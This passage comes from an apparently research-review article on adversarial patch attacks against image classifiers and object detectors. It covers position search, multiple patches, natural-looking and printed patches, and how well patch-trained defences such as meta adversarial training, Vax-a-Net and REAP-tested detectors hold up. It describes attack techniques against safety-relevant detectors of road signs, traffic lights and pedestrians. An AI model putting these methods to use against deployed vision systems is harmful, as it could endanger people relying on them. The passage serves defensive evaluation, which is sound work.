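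They then used the generator for adversarial training, with patches the same size as the squares Wu and colleagues had used on faces. Against adversarial eyeglass frames optimised for 300 steps, the resulting network was right 94.9% of the time, compared with 85.9% for their reproduction of the rectangle training with its full position search. This clear improvement may not come from the positions, because the generator also changed the patterns and Li and Ji trained the face network for 1,000 epochs. They also tested their trained networks only with attacks that did not search for a position.

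*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) reports a worse result: adversarial training defended poorly against its attack on face recognition, which can put the patch anywhere on the face except over the key features. The paper attributes this to there being too many positions for training to cover. The results for random-position training on traffic signs are evidence against this as a general rule, since a network doesn't need to see every position in every image. The explanation may still hold for larger images, which offer many more positions.

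Anyone testing a new position has to optimise the patch again for that position, because even an undefended detector can look robust to a finished patch that has only been moved. Pavlitskaya and colleagues optimised a universal patch at the centre of the image, where it removed 95% of an undefended detector's detections. Moving it by one pixel cut that to around 18%. Patches optimised at random positions removed 73.5%.

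Newer attacks automate more of the search. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that chooses a patch's position, pattern and size together, using only the detector's output scores. On an undefended YOLOv5, the attack lowered the top class's confidence below 0.10 on 77.5% of images. A version that ignored the image's content when choosing positions did just as well (78.9%), perhaps because the attack can always enlarge a patch that isn't working. The main results are for three detectors without patch training, so we don't yet know how a patch-trained detector would fare against this kind of attack.

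### Where the patches end up, and where they never go

Rao and colleagues also drew heat maps of the final patch positions. They ran the searching attack 1,000 times from different starting points, with 10 PGD steps each time, and shaded each position by how often a patch ended there. One set of maps counts every run, and the other counts only the runs that made the network give a wrong label.

Patches at nearly every position in the border could cause an error in the undefended network and the one trained on random-valued occluders. For patch-trained networks, the successful patches were concentrated in a few places, and many of the positions where patches ended up caused no errors. None of the 1,000 runs succeeded against the network trained with the full search.

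The maps support the idea that patch training shrinks the area where a patch can do harm, but that network still isn't safe, because an attacker needs only one position that works. The network got 24.4% of test images wrong against only three restarts of 50 steps, so the maps probably show just one or a few images, and 10 steps is a weak attack.

The middle of every map is blank because no patch may touch the protected centre, which rules out 289 of the 625 possible positions (46%). Rao and colleagues' results on new positions therefore only cover moving a patch around the border, and don't show what happens when it moves onto the object.

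A network trained this way could do worse against a central patch than one trained on patches everywhere. No training patch covers the central pixels, so the network may learn to rely on them more than on others. A test would need to compare the patch with a neutral occluder in the same place. Wu and colleagues include the centre in both their rectangle training and the random positions of their size sweep, but they report one accuracy for each patch size, not for each position.

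### Several patches at once

Two patches can defeat a model that withstands each of them alone. In a linear classifier, the harm from each patch adds up. A neural network can also fail because it relies on redundant clues, which let it withstand either patch but not both.

Suppose a face-recognition network can identify a person from either the eyes or the mouth. If one patch covers either feature, the network can still use the other, but two patches can hide both. Training on one patch at a time doesn't prevent this, because the network needs only one spare feature to identify the people in those training images.

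Extra patches also give the attacker far more arrangements to choose from. One 8 by 8 square can go in 625 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, while four 4 by 4 squares with the same total area can be placed in about 21 billion ways, counting those in which they overlap. Neither the attacker nor the defender can try more than a tiny fraction of these.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) uses gradients to search for arrangements of several patches. The attack gives every possible patch position a score and places patches at the few positions with the highest scores. At every step, it updates both the pixel values and the scores. If the chosen positions stop changing while the network still classifies the image correctly, the attack draws new random scores. According to Zhong and Liu, earlier patch attacks could produce only a single patch.

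Splitting a patch can make it more effective even when the total area stays the same. *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on detecting patches, compares one, two and four patches of equal total area. On image classifiers, several patches worked better than one. On object detectors, two patches worked less well than one, but the test put the two patches at a disadvantage because the researchers had only rescaled, reshaped and moved patches optimised as single ones.

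Defences with a proof of robustness are also weaker against two patches than against one. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 95.6% of images against one square covering 2% of the image, but 89.2% against two squares covering 1% each. A defence can instead treat two patches as one region that contains both, but *PatchGuard* (2020) points out that this region can become too large to defend when the patches are far apart.

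Patch-trained models have rarely been tested against several patches at once. The best-known tests used the stop-sign stickers of Wu and colleagues and the three face stickers of Tong and colleagues. Rectangle-trained networks of the original type mostly withstood these stickers, but neither test compared them with a single patch of the same total area. The road-sign benchmark of Hingun and colleagues includes a two-patch condition. *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (2023) still described defending against several patches as a challenge, after considerable work on single ones.

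Zhong and Liu studied an extreme case in which every "patch" is a single pixel. They let attackers change any 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, about 2% of the total, to any colour, and tested networks trained against two such attacks. The older one, PGD₀, follows the gradient and then cuts the result back to the permitted number of pixels, which often leaves it stuck with a poor choice. The table shows accuracy in percent. The Sparse-RS attack finds the pixels by random search, without gradients.

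| Training attack | No attack | PGD₀ | Zhong and Liu's attack (stronger of two versions) | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD₀ | 90.0 | 61.1 | 27.3 | 4.9 |
| Zhong and Liu's attack | 89.8 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 61.8 |

The network trained with PGD₀ kept 61.1% accuracy against that attack but only 4.9% against random search, although the two attacks changed the same number of pixels and differed only in where they put the changes. Training with a better search carried over far more, though some of that gain may come from Zhong and Liu allowing more changed pixels in training than in testing.

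Solid patches can be arranged in far fewer ways than 20 loose pixels, so the failure may be less severe for them. But a model trained on several patches placed at random, or by a poor search, may still not have seen the dangerous arrangements. To isolate the effect of the number of patches, a researcher could attack a network trained on one square with two or four smaller squares of the same total area, optimising their positions and patterns afresh.

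### How a patch works without touching the object

A patch beside an object hides none of it, so tolerance of occlusion can't be the whole defence. Such a patch works because a detector's score for a box also depends on pixels outside the box.

Detectors such as YOLO process the whole image in one pass. Each layer combines information from neighbouring positions, so after many layers the features at one position can depend on the entire image. This context is often useful, since a blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a boat, but it also means that something elsewhere in the picture can change the result. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) examined what happens when an object from one photograph is pasted into another. It suggests that detectors use context without being designed to, and that features from the pasted object may interfere with those of other objects.

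An attacker can optimise this interference. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) made a universal patch that lowered the mean AP50 of an undefended YOLOv3 from 55.4% to 13.8% on COCO photographs. When they counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, the score fell from 40.9% to 7.2%. The patch covered 4% to 8% of the image and could appear anywhere, so in some images it must have covered part of an object. It also drew most of the detector's candidate boxes to itself. When Lee and Kolter printed the patch and showed it to a webcam, it had less effect on objects farther from the patch.

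In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a 100 by 100 pixel patch, just under 6% of the image, in the top left corner. To rule out overlap, they tested it only on images where no object of the target category touched the patch. They also ignored false detections on the patch itself, so that only the effect on real objects counted. With patches optimised for each image, the mean AP of an undefended YOLOv2 fell from 76.0% to 55.4%. White squares and random noise in the same corner had no effect.

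Universal patches, one for each of 20 categories, did about as much damage on average, but the effect varied widely by category. The AP for aeroplanes fell from 79.3% to 29.7%, while the AP for dining tables hardly changed.

Saha and colleagues then changed how much context the detector could use. The table shows mean AP in percent for several versions of YOLOv2, each attacked with universal patches optimised against that version.

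| Detector | No patch | Patch in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Filters that see only a small area | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Trained on objects pasted into unrelated scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Trained with a penalty for using pixels outside the box | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Patch-trained, 30 attack steps | 70.5 | 50.5 |
| Patch-trained, 2,000 attack steps | 64.0 | 41.6 |

The second row is the best evidence that context is responsible. Saha and colleagues shrank the filters in the later layers so that distant pixels had much less influence on each box, and the patch stopped working completely. This lowered AP on clean images by 17 points. Penalizing the use of pixels outside the box lowered it by less than one point and undid about 40% of the patch's damage.

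### Training detectors on patches beside the object

The two patch-trained detectors did worse than the undefended one, both with and without a patch. Under attack they lost 20 and 22 points, compared with 21 for the undefended detector, so the training seems to have given them no resistance. Saha and colleagues included them only for completeness, because they considered this kind of training too computationally demanding. The version with 2,000 steps still had poor accuracy on clean images after almost six days. These results show how hard the training is to complete, but they are weak evidence of what a fully trained detector could do.

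Metzen and colleagues had much more success in 2021 with a traffic-light detector that they trained on small universal patches placed away from the lights. To test it, they optimised new universal patches for 4,000 steps, tried many combinations of step size, starting pattern and attack goal, and kept the worst result for the detector.

| Training | Mean recall under attack | Mean AP under attack |
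|---|---|---|
| No patches | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| One evolving patch | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Meta adversarial training, patches started as noise | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Meta adversarial training, patches started as pieces of photographs | 0.42 | 0.38 |

All four detectors had a mean AP of 0.41 without a patch, so the last one lost only 0.03 under attack. The pool of ten patches and the repeated gradient steps both seem to help. Mean AP under attack was 0.27 with one gradient step instead of three, and 0.17 with one step and a single patch. These scores are more lenient than AP50 because Metzen and colleagues counted a box as correct at 10% overlap.

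Recall shows that training on one evolving patch was already enough to stop the attack from hiding many lights. The differences in AP came mostly from false detections on or near the patch. The patches that caused them often looked like traffic lights. This attack is simpler than the one Saha and colleagues studied, because the error comes from the patch itself and requires no context.

Saha and colleagues measured the loss of real objects. By that measure, the traffic-light attack was mild even against the undefended detector, and its patch covered about a thirteenth as much of the image as theirs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a detector can learn to resist small patches beside the object, but it doesn't show that the same training would work against a patch as large as theirs.

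It also does not test new positions, because the test patches had the same size and range of positions as the training patches. It does not show what a patch on the traffic light itself would do, although the housing is an obvious place for a sticker.

The patch pattern did change between training and testing. The detector trained on one evolving patch, which had started as random noise, kept a mean AP of 0.40 when the test patches also started as noise. The mean AP fell to 0.29 when they started as pieces of photographs, and to 0.26 when the attack used only smooth patterns without fine detail.

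## Patterns and attack methods not used in training

In the 2021 paper with the traffic-light detector, Metzen and colleagues also tested image classifiers, where the attack's starting pattern mattered far more.

### Same patch size, different search

They trained networks on Tiny ImageNet against patches of 24 by 24 pixels, or 14% of the image. They then attacked each network with new universal patches of the same size, over the same range of positions. The four attacks differed only in how they looked for a harmful pattern:

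- The noise-started attack begins with random pixel values.
- The photograph-started attack begins with a real photograph, cropped or shrunk to the size of the patch. It works better still if the attacker tries many photographs and starts from the most harmful one.
- The low-frequency attack filters fine detail out of the pattern at every step, which leaves smooth shapes and broad areas of colour.
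- The transfer attack runs alongside training. After each epoch, it starts from whichever earlier patch now does the most harm, so it can catch patches that still work but that a fresh search no longer finds.

Metzen and colleagues ran the first three attacks for 2,500 steps, with seven step sizes and three other settings for each, and kept the lowest accuracy. Each row of the table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five networks.

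| Training | No patch | Noise start | Photograph start | Low frequency | Transfer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 55 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Image-specific patches | 57 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 6 |
| One new patch per batch | 58 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 33 | 6 |
| One evolving patch | 49 | 41 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Meta adversarial training, started from noise | 58 | 56 | 32 | 26 | 52 | 23 |
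| Meta adversarial training, started from photographs | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 | 55 | 53 |

The network trained on one evolving patch kept 41% accuracy against attacks that started from noise but only 9% against attacks that started from photographs. In meta adversarial training, the large pool of patches wasn't enough by itself to prevent a large drop. Accuracy fell from 56% to 23% in the worst case when the pool started as noise, compared with a worst case of 53% when it started as photographs.

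Both attacks can produce any pattern of 24 by 24 pixels, so a perfect search would do equally well from either starting point. The evolving-patch network's true accuracy against universal patches is therefore at most 9%. The 41% figure reflects a poor search and isn't evidence that the network resists noise-like patches but fails on photograph-like ones.

The attack restricted to low-frequency patterns cut accuracy to 15%, while the unrestricted attack, starting from noise, left it at 41%. These smooth patterns are a subset of all patterns, so the unrestricted attack could also have found a patch at least as damaging, but it didn't. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the low-frequency filter makes the optimisation better behaved.

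In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They pasted squares cut from these textures into photographs, choosing the texture and position without using gradients. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against a range of ordinary networks. Patches of a single colour rarely produced the wrong label the attacker wanted, because they hide evidence for the right class without adding any for another. A piece of a photograph already contains such evidence, which may explain why photographs make such good starting points, as the search may begin much closer to a pattern that works.

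*PatchAttack* also defeated a network trained against faint whole-image noise, but this says little about networks trained against patches.

### Longer attacks and more restarts

A longer attack can give a very different result, even with the same kind of starting pattern. Rao and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with patches at random positions, varying the number of PGD steps and always using three restarts. The table gives robust test error in percent.

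| Training patches | 10 steps | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Random-valued occluders | 54.7 | 76.1 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 |
| Fixed position | 31.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 |
| Random positions | 16.4 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 |

For the random-position network, nearly all of the increase in error came after step 100. The error changed by only 0.4 points between 10, 25 and 50 steps, so someone who tried only those settings could reasonably have decided that the attack had converged. Their estimate of the error would have been at least 40 points too low.

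More restarts don't reliably make up for short runs. Thirty restarts of 100 steps take the same 3,000 steps per image as three restarts of 1,000. On the random-position network, the short runs gave an error of 33.0%, compared with 57.2% for the long ones. On the fixed-position network the errors were almost equal, at 71.2% for the short runs and 73.9% for the long ones. On the network trained with random-valued occluders, the short runs gave a slightly higher error.

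Other attack settings also affect how robust a network appears. When Metzen and colleagues started their attack from noise, only a few of their settings greatly reduced the accuracy of the networks trained on image-specific patches or on one new patch per batch. With a badly chosen step size, these networks would have looked robust, although their worst-case accuracy was 6%.

### Overfitting to a weak attack, or a real limit

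A patch-trained network that fails against a stronger attack may have overfitted to a weak training attack, or the patch may do more damage than a network of that kind can learn to withstand. Telling these explanations apart requires retraining the network with a stronger attack while keeping everything else the same.

Rao and colleagues doubled the number of attack steps used in training from 25 to 50, which nearly halved the random-position network's error on CIFAR-10. The patch size and type of network stayed the same, so nearly half of the original error was avoidable. The extra steps didn't help on traffic signs, so short training attacks probably weren't the problem there.

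In a similar experiment, switching from noise to photographs in meta adversarial training raised worst-case accuracy from 23% to 53%, so most of the earlier failure came from the training patches. The improved network's accuracy without a patch was 59%, so a real limit could explain at most the remaining 6-point gap.

When different attacks find the same pattern, it is also more likely, though not certain, that they have found the worst patch available. For example, three attacks with different starts and settings on the traffic-light detector trained with patches started from photographs all ended with a red and cyan pattern, which didn't really fool the detector.

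A network can also defeat gradient-based attacks by making its gradients uninformative, so Metzen and colleagues added an attack that uses random search. The network trained with meta adversarial training kept 56.9% accuracy against it, so misleading gradients probably don't explain that network's good results. The evolving-patch network fell to 26.7%, well below the 41% it had kept against a 2,500-step gradient attack that started from noise. This suggests its gradients were misleading the gradient attack, although the paper doesn't say whether the random search made universal patches, as the gradient attacks did.

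### From image-specific to universal patches

Universal patches, which use the same pattern on every image, are a new kind of patch for a network trained on image-specific ones. In theory, though, they are an easier test, because the training attack could also have used one pattern for every image.

Rao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training with the full position search cut the error against a universal patch from 74.8% to 9.1%, but image-specific patches still caused a 45.1% error. A universal patch has to work on many images, so it can't exploit the peculiarities of any one of them.

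However, the 9.1% comes from a fairly mild test. The patch targeted a single class and stayed in the same place on every image, and Rao and colleagues don't describe anything like the range of starting patterns and step sizes that Metzen and colleagues tried.

Metzen and colleagues provide a counterexample. Their network trained on image-specific patches kept only 6% accuracy against universal patches, hardly better than the undefended network's 2%, probably because the training attack was weak. The attack started from new random noise for each image and took five steps, with step sizes drawn from the same wide range as in meta adversarial training. About two-thirds of these step sizes were too small to change a pixel by more than 5% of its range in five steps, so most of the training patches were little more than random noise.

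Small steps matter less in meta adversarial training because it stores the patterns, so the changes add up over many batches. But step size can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on one new patch per batch also ended at 6%, even though its steps of 0.2 were large enough to reach any pixel value in five steps.

Training on universal patches gives no comparable assurance against image-specific ones, because a patch fitted to one photograph may work where no universal patch does. The 53% worst case came only from universal gradient attacks, so it doesn't measure how well the network would resist a patch made for a single image.

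### Training on patches from a generator

Optimising a universal patch can take minutes, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. *Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) instead trains a second network, a generator, to produce a patch in less than a second. The generator receives random numbers and a target class and returns a 64 by 64 pixel pattern. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to fool the classifier, and the classifier, which learns to label images correctly despite the patch.

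The method places round patches anywhere in the image and varies their size from 1% to 25% of the image. Gittings and colleagues used it to retrain three ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

They then tested the classifiers with two attacks not used in training. One optimises the pixels directly, as Brown and colleagues did in 2017. The other uses a "deep image prior", a small network that the attacker optimises to draw the patch, which favours patterns that look more like natural images. The table shows accuracy in percent with patches covering 10% of the image. "Old" patches were optimised on the undefended classifier, and "new" patches on the retrained classifier.

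| Classifier | Attack | Undefended | Retrained, old patches | Retrained, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Pixels | 4.1 | 64.2 | 41.0 |
| VGG-19 | Image prior | 1.6 | 64.3 | 42.2 |
| Inception-v3 | Pixels | 6.8 | 68.4 | 51.3 |
| Inception-v3 | Image prior | 8.2 | 68.9 | 53.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Pixels | 9.3 | 75.0 | 60.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Image prior | 8.7 | 74.6 | 54.6 |

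The choice between the two attacks made little difference, so the training carried over to new ways of making patches. It mattered much more whether the attacker had optimised the patch on the retrained classifier, and the effect of doing so grew with patch size. When patches covered 25% of the image, VGG-19 was right 49.5% of the time against old pixel-optimised patches and 14.7% against ones optimised on the retrained classifier.

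Gittings and colleagues conclude that the classifiers became more robust rather than just hiding their gradients. The results give this some support, because an attacker with useless gradients would do better with old patches than with new ones, and the new ones worked better. But it's hard to be sure without testing attacks that start from photographs, which were so effective against the networks of Metzen and colleagues.

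Every patch was also designed to produce a particular wrong label. On the retrained VGG-19, new pixel-optimised patches covering 10% of the image produced their target label only 5.3% of the time, although the model misclassified 59% of the images. An attack designed to produce any wrong label might have caused more errors.

The method worked much less well on detectors. In 2021, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse applied it to five detectors in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, using patches meant to make the detector report an object that isn't there. They also tested patches of random noise to measure the effect of occlusion alone. The scores are mean AP in percent for the retrained detectors.

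| Detector | Random noise | Old, pixels | Old, image prior | New, pixels | New, image prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 33.1 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 38.9 | 36.6 | 23.3 | 7.3 | 19.6 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 33.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.1 | 28.3 | 14.3 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 20.4 | 14.9 | 17.6 |

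Pixel-optimised patches made before the detectors were retrained did little more harm than noise on four of the five detectors, so by that test the training succeeded. Image-prior patches, also made before the retraining, lowered the scores far more, so the style of the pattern was enough to undo much of the protection. Gittings and colleagues suspect that their generator couldn't produce anything similar enough to the image-prior patches.

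New patches optimised against the retrained detector removed most of its remaining accuracy. The first Faster R-CNN scored 5.6% against new pixel-optimised patches, while the undefended detector scored 3.9% against patches optimised against it. The paper's claim that the defence carries over to unseen attacks therefore holds mainly for attackers who don't optimise against the retrained detector.

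### Old patches and fresh ones

In a 2025 experiment that isolates the effect of the patch pattern more cleanly, Lee and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 detector on half clean images and half images with patches from a fixed set of 50. Training cut the attack success rate of those patches from 62.1% to 16.2%. When they reran the attack on the trained detector to make new patches, the success rate rose back to 58.8%.

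The attack method was the same, and the patches differed only in being optimised on the new weights. The detector had learned to handle 50 patterns and very little beyond them, which is the overfitting Metzen and colleagues had warned about. Lee and colleagues nevertheless present the 3.3-point improvement as a gain in the detector's inherent robustness, which seems to overstate the result.

Even the 16.2% may make the detector look more robust than it is. By the stricter measure of AP, the trained detector scored 75.5% on images with the patches used in training and 46.8% on clean images. Patches shouldn't make objects easier to find, so perhaps the patched test images overlapped with the training images, or the detector had learned to treat a patch as a sign of an object.

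### Natural-looking patches

Many recent attacks use patches designed to avoid looking suspicious to people. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes two ways to make such patches with image generators. One trains a generator together with a second network that penalises unrealistic patches. The other alters the compressed code that a diffusion model turns into an image, and keeps the part of the model that produces the image fixed so that the patch stays realistic.

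Natural-looking patches are a small subset of all patches, so the best of them can't be more harmful than the best unrestricted patch. The results in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. On all eight undefended detectors the paper tested, a natural-looking patch did less damage than AdvPatch, an older attack with no such restriction. On a scale where the detector's results without a patch count as 100%, YOLOv5 scored 19.8% with the natural-looking patch and 13.4% with AdvPatch.

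The image-prior results show that a patch-trained detector could still be more vulnerable to natural-looking patches than to the noisy ones it trained on. Li and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this directly. A Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT had an AP50 of 86.3% against natural-looking patches from an image generator, compared with 54.4% for an undefended Faster R-CNN. Against T-SEA, an attack designed to carry over between detectors, the scores were 90.9% and 31.7%.

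All of these patches were made on the undefended detector. The same PBCAT detector scored 77.6% against AdvPatch patches optimised on it directly, so it would probably score lower against natural-looking patches optimised the same way.

Attacks have also improved since then. Yan and colleagues designed an attack to simultaneously lower the detector's confidence, shift its boxes and disrupt the step that removes duplicate boxes. This attack did more damage than AdvPatch on all eight detectors and left Faster R-CNN with 28.4% instead of 39.4%. *AdvTiles* (2026), which makes natural-looking camouflage clothing from small optimised tiles, reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors.

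Yan and colleagues attacked eight detectors, none of which had been trained against patches. PBCAT's 77.6% was measured against AdvPatch, the weaker attack in Yan and colleagues' comparison, so it probably overstates how well the detector would do against a patch made with the newer method.

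## Printed and photographed patches

The tests of patch-trained models described so far used software to insert the patch into the image. An attacker's sticker is printed, placed in a real scene and photographed, and each step changes the pattern.

### What the printer and the camera do to a patch

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a patch's effect remains after printing. The researchers made patches for five objects, including a stop sign and a cup, to attack two undefended detectors, and printed them on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. The table shows the detectors' average confidence in the real object.

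| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Same patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The printed patches kept only about a fifth to a quarter of the digital patches' effect, and the loss varied a lot between objects. YOLOv3's confidence in the stop sign rose from 0.82 to 0.99 when the patch was printed instead of digital, and its confidence in the cup rose from 0.24 to 0.58.

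Some of this loss comes from colour. Biton and colleagues found that 99.34% of the pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the prints. This figure overstates the effect of printing, because it counts changes of a single brightness level, and 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest change to any pixel is more informative. It averaged 221 levels out of 255 after printing, compared with 75 between successive photographs.

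Lighting narrows the range of brightness further. Hingun and colleagues describe it with two numbers for each sign, α for contrast and β for brightness:

$$d' = \alpha d + \beta$$

Here d is a pixel value in the digital patch, from 0 to 1, and d′ is its value in the photograph. If a shaded sign has an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.2, black becomes 0.2 and white becomes 0.5, so the photographed patch has only 30% of its original contrast.

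Distance and viewing angle determine how many pixels the patch gets. For a camera with a focal length of F pixels, a flat patch of width W at distance z, turned by an angle θ, appears about this many pixels wide:

$$\frac{F\,W\cos\theta}{z}$$

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 25 centimetres wide spans 50 pixels at 5 metres but only about 8 at 30 metres. If the attacker optimised a pattern of 64 by 64 pixels, each camera pixel at 30 metres averages about 60 pattern pixels. Turning the patch by 60 degrees halves its apparent width. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that this averaging mixes neighbouring colours and smooths away fine patterns. Poor focus and movement blur a patch similarly.

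A patch that still works after being printed and photographed is therefore likely to have a coarse pattern, which some patch-trained models could handle poorly. For example, Metzen and colleagues' network trained on one evolving patch was much less accurate against smooth patterns than against attacks that started from noise. Printing weakens a given patch, but it also pushes attackers towards patterns the model may not have seen in training.

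Attackers can plan for most of these changes. A common method, Expectation over Transformation, optimises the patch over many random rotations, sizes, perspectives and brightness levels, so it doesn't depend on one view. According to *AdvScene*, attackers also commonly add penalties for unprintable colours and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. With these measures, patches can keep much of their strength. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success rates for its patches after printing, both in photographs of the prints and in real scenes. The large loss that Biton and colleagues measured therefore applies to two particular attacks, and other patches may lose much less.

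Papers with "physical" in the title don't always use printed patches. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for example, optimises its patches over rotations of up to 20 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10%, but applies every patch digitally.

### Is digital robustness a lower bound?

Because printing usually weakens a patch, many researchers consider digital tests harder. Wu and colleagues simulated their eyeglass frames and stickers without considering viewpoint or printability, and reasoned that this made their attacker somewhat stronger than a real one. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests of PBCAT are sufficient because patches and adversarial clothing succeed more often in image files than in front of a camera. On this view, a model should be at least as accurate against a printed attack as it is against the digital version.

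This form of the inclusion argument holds if the digital attacker could have made every photograph of the printed patch and the model withstands every image that attacker can make.

Photographed patches can easily fall outside the digital threat set. Metzen and colleagues tested their traffic-light detector with patches 64 pixels wide. A printed patch that is 64 pixels wide in a photograph taken from 10 metres is 128 pixels wide from 5 metres, and covers four times the area. A square patch photographed from the side no longer appears as an upright square. A patch can also cast a shadow or reflection on pixels outside its outline, and a bright one may make the camera darken the whole picture.

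The digital result also depends on how well the attack searches for a patch, and a physical attack can beat it. Biton and colleagues projected a pattern onto a cup, photographed it, adjusted the pattern according to the detector's response and repeated the process. The detector's confidence in the cup was 1.0 without a patch, 0.4 with a digital patch and 1.0 again with a print of that patch. With the projected pattern, the detector missed the cup completely. This attack accounted for the real camera and lighting from the start, so they could not weaken the pattern later.

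In this example, the detector was undefended, the object stayed still, and the projected patterns changed the image more than the printed patches did. Even so, a digital score is not an upper limit on what a physical attacker can achieve.

A new camera or an unfamiliar street may also cause the model to make more mistakes without any patch, so its accuracy could fall below its accuracy in the digital test even though the printed patch is weaker. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a finished digital patch usually does less harm once printed.

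### Rendered patches on 14,651 real signs

Some digital tests differ so much from real conditions that they are poor evidence of how a model would perform on a street. Hingun and colleagues built their road-sign benchmark, REAP, to bring digital tests closer to real photographs without printing thousands of patches. It contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world.

For each sign, Hingun and colleagues' software traces the outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it, and picks four reference points that determine the perspective. Triangular signs provide only three points, so their patches get a simpler transformation. The software estimates α and β from the range of brightness on the real sign. The researchers checked the reference points by hand and corrected the errors.

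The result is the usual pasting formula with two extra operations:

$$x' = (1 - g(m))\,x + g(m)\,g(\ell(d))$$

The function ℓ adjusts the patch's lighting, and g fits both the patch and its mask to the sign. Pixels along the edge of the transformed mask can have values between 0 and 1, so the patch blends into the sign.

To check their rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, each with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs. They then rendered the same patch onto the photograph without one and compared it with the printed patch. With the full perspective transformation, the patch's corners had a typical error of 1.13, presumably in pixels, compared with 1.72 when they only moved and scaled the patch. The typical error in brightness was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rendered patches therefore look roughly right, but they don't report whether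 detectors responded to rendered and printed patches in the same way.

They then attacked three types of detector, each in an undefended and a patch-trained version. They made one patch for each of 100 classes of sign, using five photographs that were not part of the test. The table shows the percentage of signs that the detectors missed or mislabelled.

| Patch, in inches | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN, trained | YOLOF | YOLOF, trained | DINO | DINO, trained |
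|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 3.1 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| One 10 by 10 | 15.4 | 3.8 | 33.7 | 22.5 | 32.0 | 1.8 |
| One 10 by 20 | 22.4 | 6.1 | 42.7 | 27.1 | 35.4 | 1.2 |
| Two 10 by 20 | 50.0 | 13.9 | 72.8 | 57.7 | 62.8 | 3.6 |

Adversarial training helped all three detectors, but how much it helped depended on the patch and the detector. For Faster R-CNN, it recovered all of the performance lost to the smallest patch, 90% of that lost to the 10 by 20 patch and 79% of that lost to two such patches. For YOLOF, it recovered 74%, 64% and 28%, respectively. The trained DINO did better with patches than without them, which Hingun and colleagues suspect is due to overfitting.

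YOLOF's sharp decline with two patches has several possible causes. The second patch doubles the total area and adds a second location, and the benchmark has no single 20 by 20 inch patch to separate the two effects. Two 10 by 20 inch patches also cover about 37% of a stop sign at the benchmark's standard size, and about 58% of a round sign, the most common shape. Without results for a neutral occluder of the same size, it is unclear how many of the extra errors come from the adversarial pattern.

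The results also depend on the version of the benchmark. REAP-S, an alternative version, sorts the same kinds of signs into only 11 classes by shape and size, and gives the attacker 50 photographs per class instead of five. On REAP-S, the trained Faster R-CNN missed or mislabelled 17.4% of signs without a patch and 59.3% of signs with two large patches, compared with 3.1% and 13.9% in the main version. Hingun and colleagues had expected the simpler version to favour the defender. The attacker's larger set of photographs may be one reason it didn't. If so, the main results partly reflect how little data the attacker had.

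### Drawn signs and real ones

Hingun and colleagues also compared tests on real signs with a simpler test common in earlier work. For the simpler test, they added a patch to a clean drawing of each type of sign, then pasted the drawing, slightly rotated, at a random position on a street photograph. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Faster R-CNN. The real signs come from REAP-S, and the patches on them are still rendered.

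| Patch, in inches | Undefended, drawn signs | Undefended, real signs | Trained, drawn signs | Trained, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 10 by 10 | 73.1 | 39.2 | 43.9 | 5.1 |
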